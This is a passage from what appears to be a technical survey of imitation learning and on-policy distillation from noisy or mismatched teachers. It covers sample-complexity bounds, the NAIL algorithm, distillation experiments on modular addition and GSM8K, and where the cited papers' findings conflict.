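The constant κ limits how often the noise produces actions that the clean policies rarely take, and it is 1 if those policies are deterministic. This bound already assumes that the learner knows η and ν and corrects its likelihoods for them. Matching lower bounds show that no offline learner can avoid the exponential factor.

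| Noise η | Horizon T | Recordings without noise | Offline factor, (1 − η)^(−T−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 37% | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.6% | 187 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 0.004% | about 31,600 |

The cost is therefore modest as long as η is not much larger than 1/T.

An interactive learner compares its answers with the noisy expert's in the states the learner visits. For fixed κ, the corresponding factor is (1 − η)⁻² at any horizon, or about 1.1 when η = 0.05.

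An algorithm called NAIL uses this comparison and keeps a weight for every policy in the class. In each round, it runs the weighted mixture of policies and asks the noisy expert about every state it visits. It then raises the weight of policies whose noisy versions make the expert's answers likely. NAIL takes on the order of T²·log|Π|/(α²(1 − η)²) rounds to bring D² down to α. The lower bound grows only linearly in T, which leaves an unexplained gap of a factor of T between the two bounds.

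If the clean expert is deterministic, the learner doesn't need to know the noise. Suppose ν never gives any single action a probability above ρ. The correct action then appears with probability at least 1 − η, and any wrong action with probability at most ηρ. The correct action is therefore the most likely one whenever η(1 + ρ) < 1. A variant of NAIL uses this fact, and the number of rounds it needs doesn't depend on T. With a large vocabulary and evenly spread noise, the condition can hold even when η exceeds ½.

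### Modular addition and GSM8K

In its experiments, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* replaced the weights with ordinary gradient training. The practical version of NAIL differs from standard on-policy distillation mainly in that the student always picks its most probable token instead of sampling one.

In the first task, a small transformer added 31 numbers modulo 7 and wrote out its intermediate results. The noisy teacher had a 0.2 probability of replacing each token with a random one, and after its first error it wrote only random tokens. About 1 in 1,000 runs of 31 tokens would contain no replacements. With a clean teacher, most methods worked, and cloning learned fastest. With the noisy teacher, both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from more than a million interactions.

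Interaction alone was therefore not enough. A student that samples its tokens makes random errors, and after an error this teacher gives no useful guidance. The theorems assume a milder kind of noise, whose amount doesn't depend on earlier mistakes.

On GSM8K, the teacher was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and the student had 270 million. The clean teacher sampled at temperature 1 and solved 59.89% of the test problems. The noisy teacher sampled at temperature 4, which makes unlikely tokens much more common, and solved none. Every interactive method did much better than cloning when the teacher was clean, but only the version of NAIL that minimizes the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence scored above zero when the teacher was noisy.

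A student a quarter of the teacher's size probably can't represent it, so misfit may explain the result with the clean teacher. The student can also learn more from the noisy teacher than a score of zero suggests. Raising the temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities without changing their order, so a student given those probabilities can still learn which token the teacher ranks highest.

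### What reverse-KL distillation can't guarantee

On-policy distillation usually minimizes the reverse divergence, the average of log(P_π/P_E) over trajectories the student generates. A small student can then concentrate on the part of the teacher's behaviour it can reproduce. Liu and colleagues asked how many episodes a student needs when its policy class doesn't contain the teacher. They separate two choices that practical methods often combine: whether the student or the teacher generates the text, and whether the student receives the teacher's probabilities for all actions or only for the one taken.

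| Who generates the trajectories | Teacher reveals all probabilities | Teacher reveals one probability |
|---|---|---|
| Student | order B | at least B·m/log m |
| Teacher | order B | order B |

Each entry in the table is the factor C_est that multiplies log|Π|/n. In the right-hand column, B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between any trajectory's probability under the learner and its probability under the expert. The left-hand column needs only a weaker condition. m is the smallest of |A|, |Π| and e^B.

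Because of the factor m, online learning can need far more samples than offline learning. Suppose the teacher strongly prefers one of 1,000 actions. A recording of the teacher shows which one immediately. A student that tries one action at a time and receives only that action's score needs about 500 attempts on average.

Training with an ordinary objective can also settle on the wrong policy. Liu and colleagues construct a two-step problem with a good policy and a bad one. The good policy would do badly in a state that it almost never reaches but the bad policy often enters. If training starts with the bad policy and scores both policies on the states visited so far, the good one looks worse, and the learner may never switch to it. This failure has a probability of at least ¼ even after on the order of B³ episodes. Li and Zhang's skier made a similar mistake.

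Their remedy multiplies each loss by min{1, P_π/P_rollout}, where P_π and P_rollout are the probabilities that the evaluated policy and the policy that generated the text reach that point. States that the evaluated policy would rarely visit therefore add little to its loss. The algorithm also caps the total loss per trajectory at 1. When the learner can see all the teacher's probabilities, the algorithm achieves C_app and C_est of order B, which is the best possible combination. But it has to evaluate every policy in the class, and Liu and colleagues didn't test it on language models. B can also grow in proportion to T, so the bound may still depend on the horizon.

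### Where the accounts conflict

The papers disagree most clearly about students and teachers with the same architecture. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* starts from the observation that on-policy distillation beats fine-tuning even when the teacher is the student's own model improved by reinforcement learning, and proposes noise as the explanation. Zhang and colleagues tested this arrangement on three tasks and found no advantage for on-policy distillation. The noise study's results don't contradict this finding, since cloning learned fastest from the clean teacher in modular addition and the GSM8K student was smaller than its teacher. Noise may still matter for teachers that err more often or write longer answers than those Zhang and colleagues used.

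Liu and colleagues' favourable result for recordings also doesn't contradict the barrier that Zhang and colleagues prove at T = 1. The result assumes that the teacher gives some probability to every answer a student might produce, and in Zhang and colleagues' example the teacher never gives the wrong one. Even if the teacher gave it occasionally, the guarantee would be too loose to rule out a student that earns no reward. The best student always gives an answer to which the teacher assigns probability 1/C, so its reverse divergence is log C, or 6.9 for C = 1,000. The guarantee then allows a divergence of order 6.9·B, but no student's divergence can exceed B under these assumptions. Liu and colleagues' bounds are informative when some student is close to the teacher, whereas the barrier appears when the best student earns full reward despite being far from the teacher.

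"Cannot represent the expert" also has two meanings in this literature. For Zhang and colleagues, the student can't produce the expert's answer. In Viano and colleagues' theorem, the learner can take any action, but we can't specify a small policy class that is sure to contain the expert. Joshi and colleagues could prove that recordings are enough at T = 1 if the learner has a small class of candidate rewards, because their learner is free to give the expert's usual answer. A real student model may have both limitations, and OVI's theorem doesn't cover a student that can't carry out the policy derived from its Q-functions.

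The gains from DAgger-style training on software tasks don't show which of these explanations is right, because the students were much smaller than their teacher and worked over many turns, and the teacher's recorded attempts could contain errors. An experiment that varied the student's size and the teacher's error rate separately, while giving every method the same feedback, would show how much each contributes.
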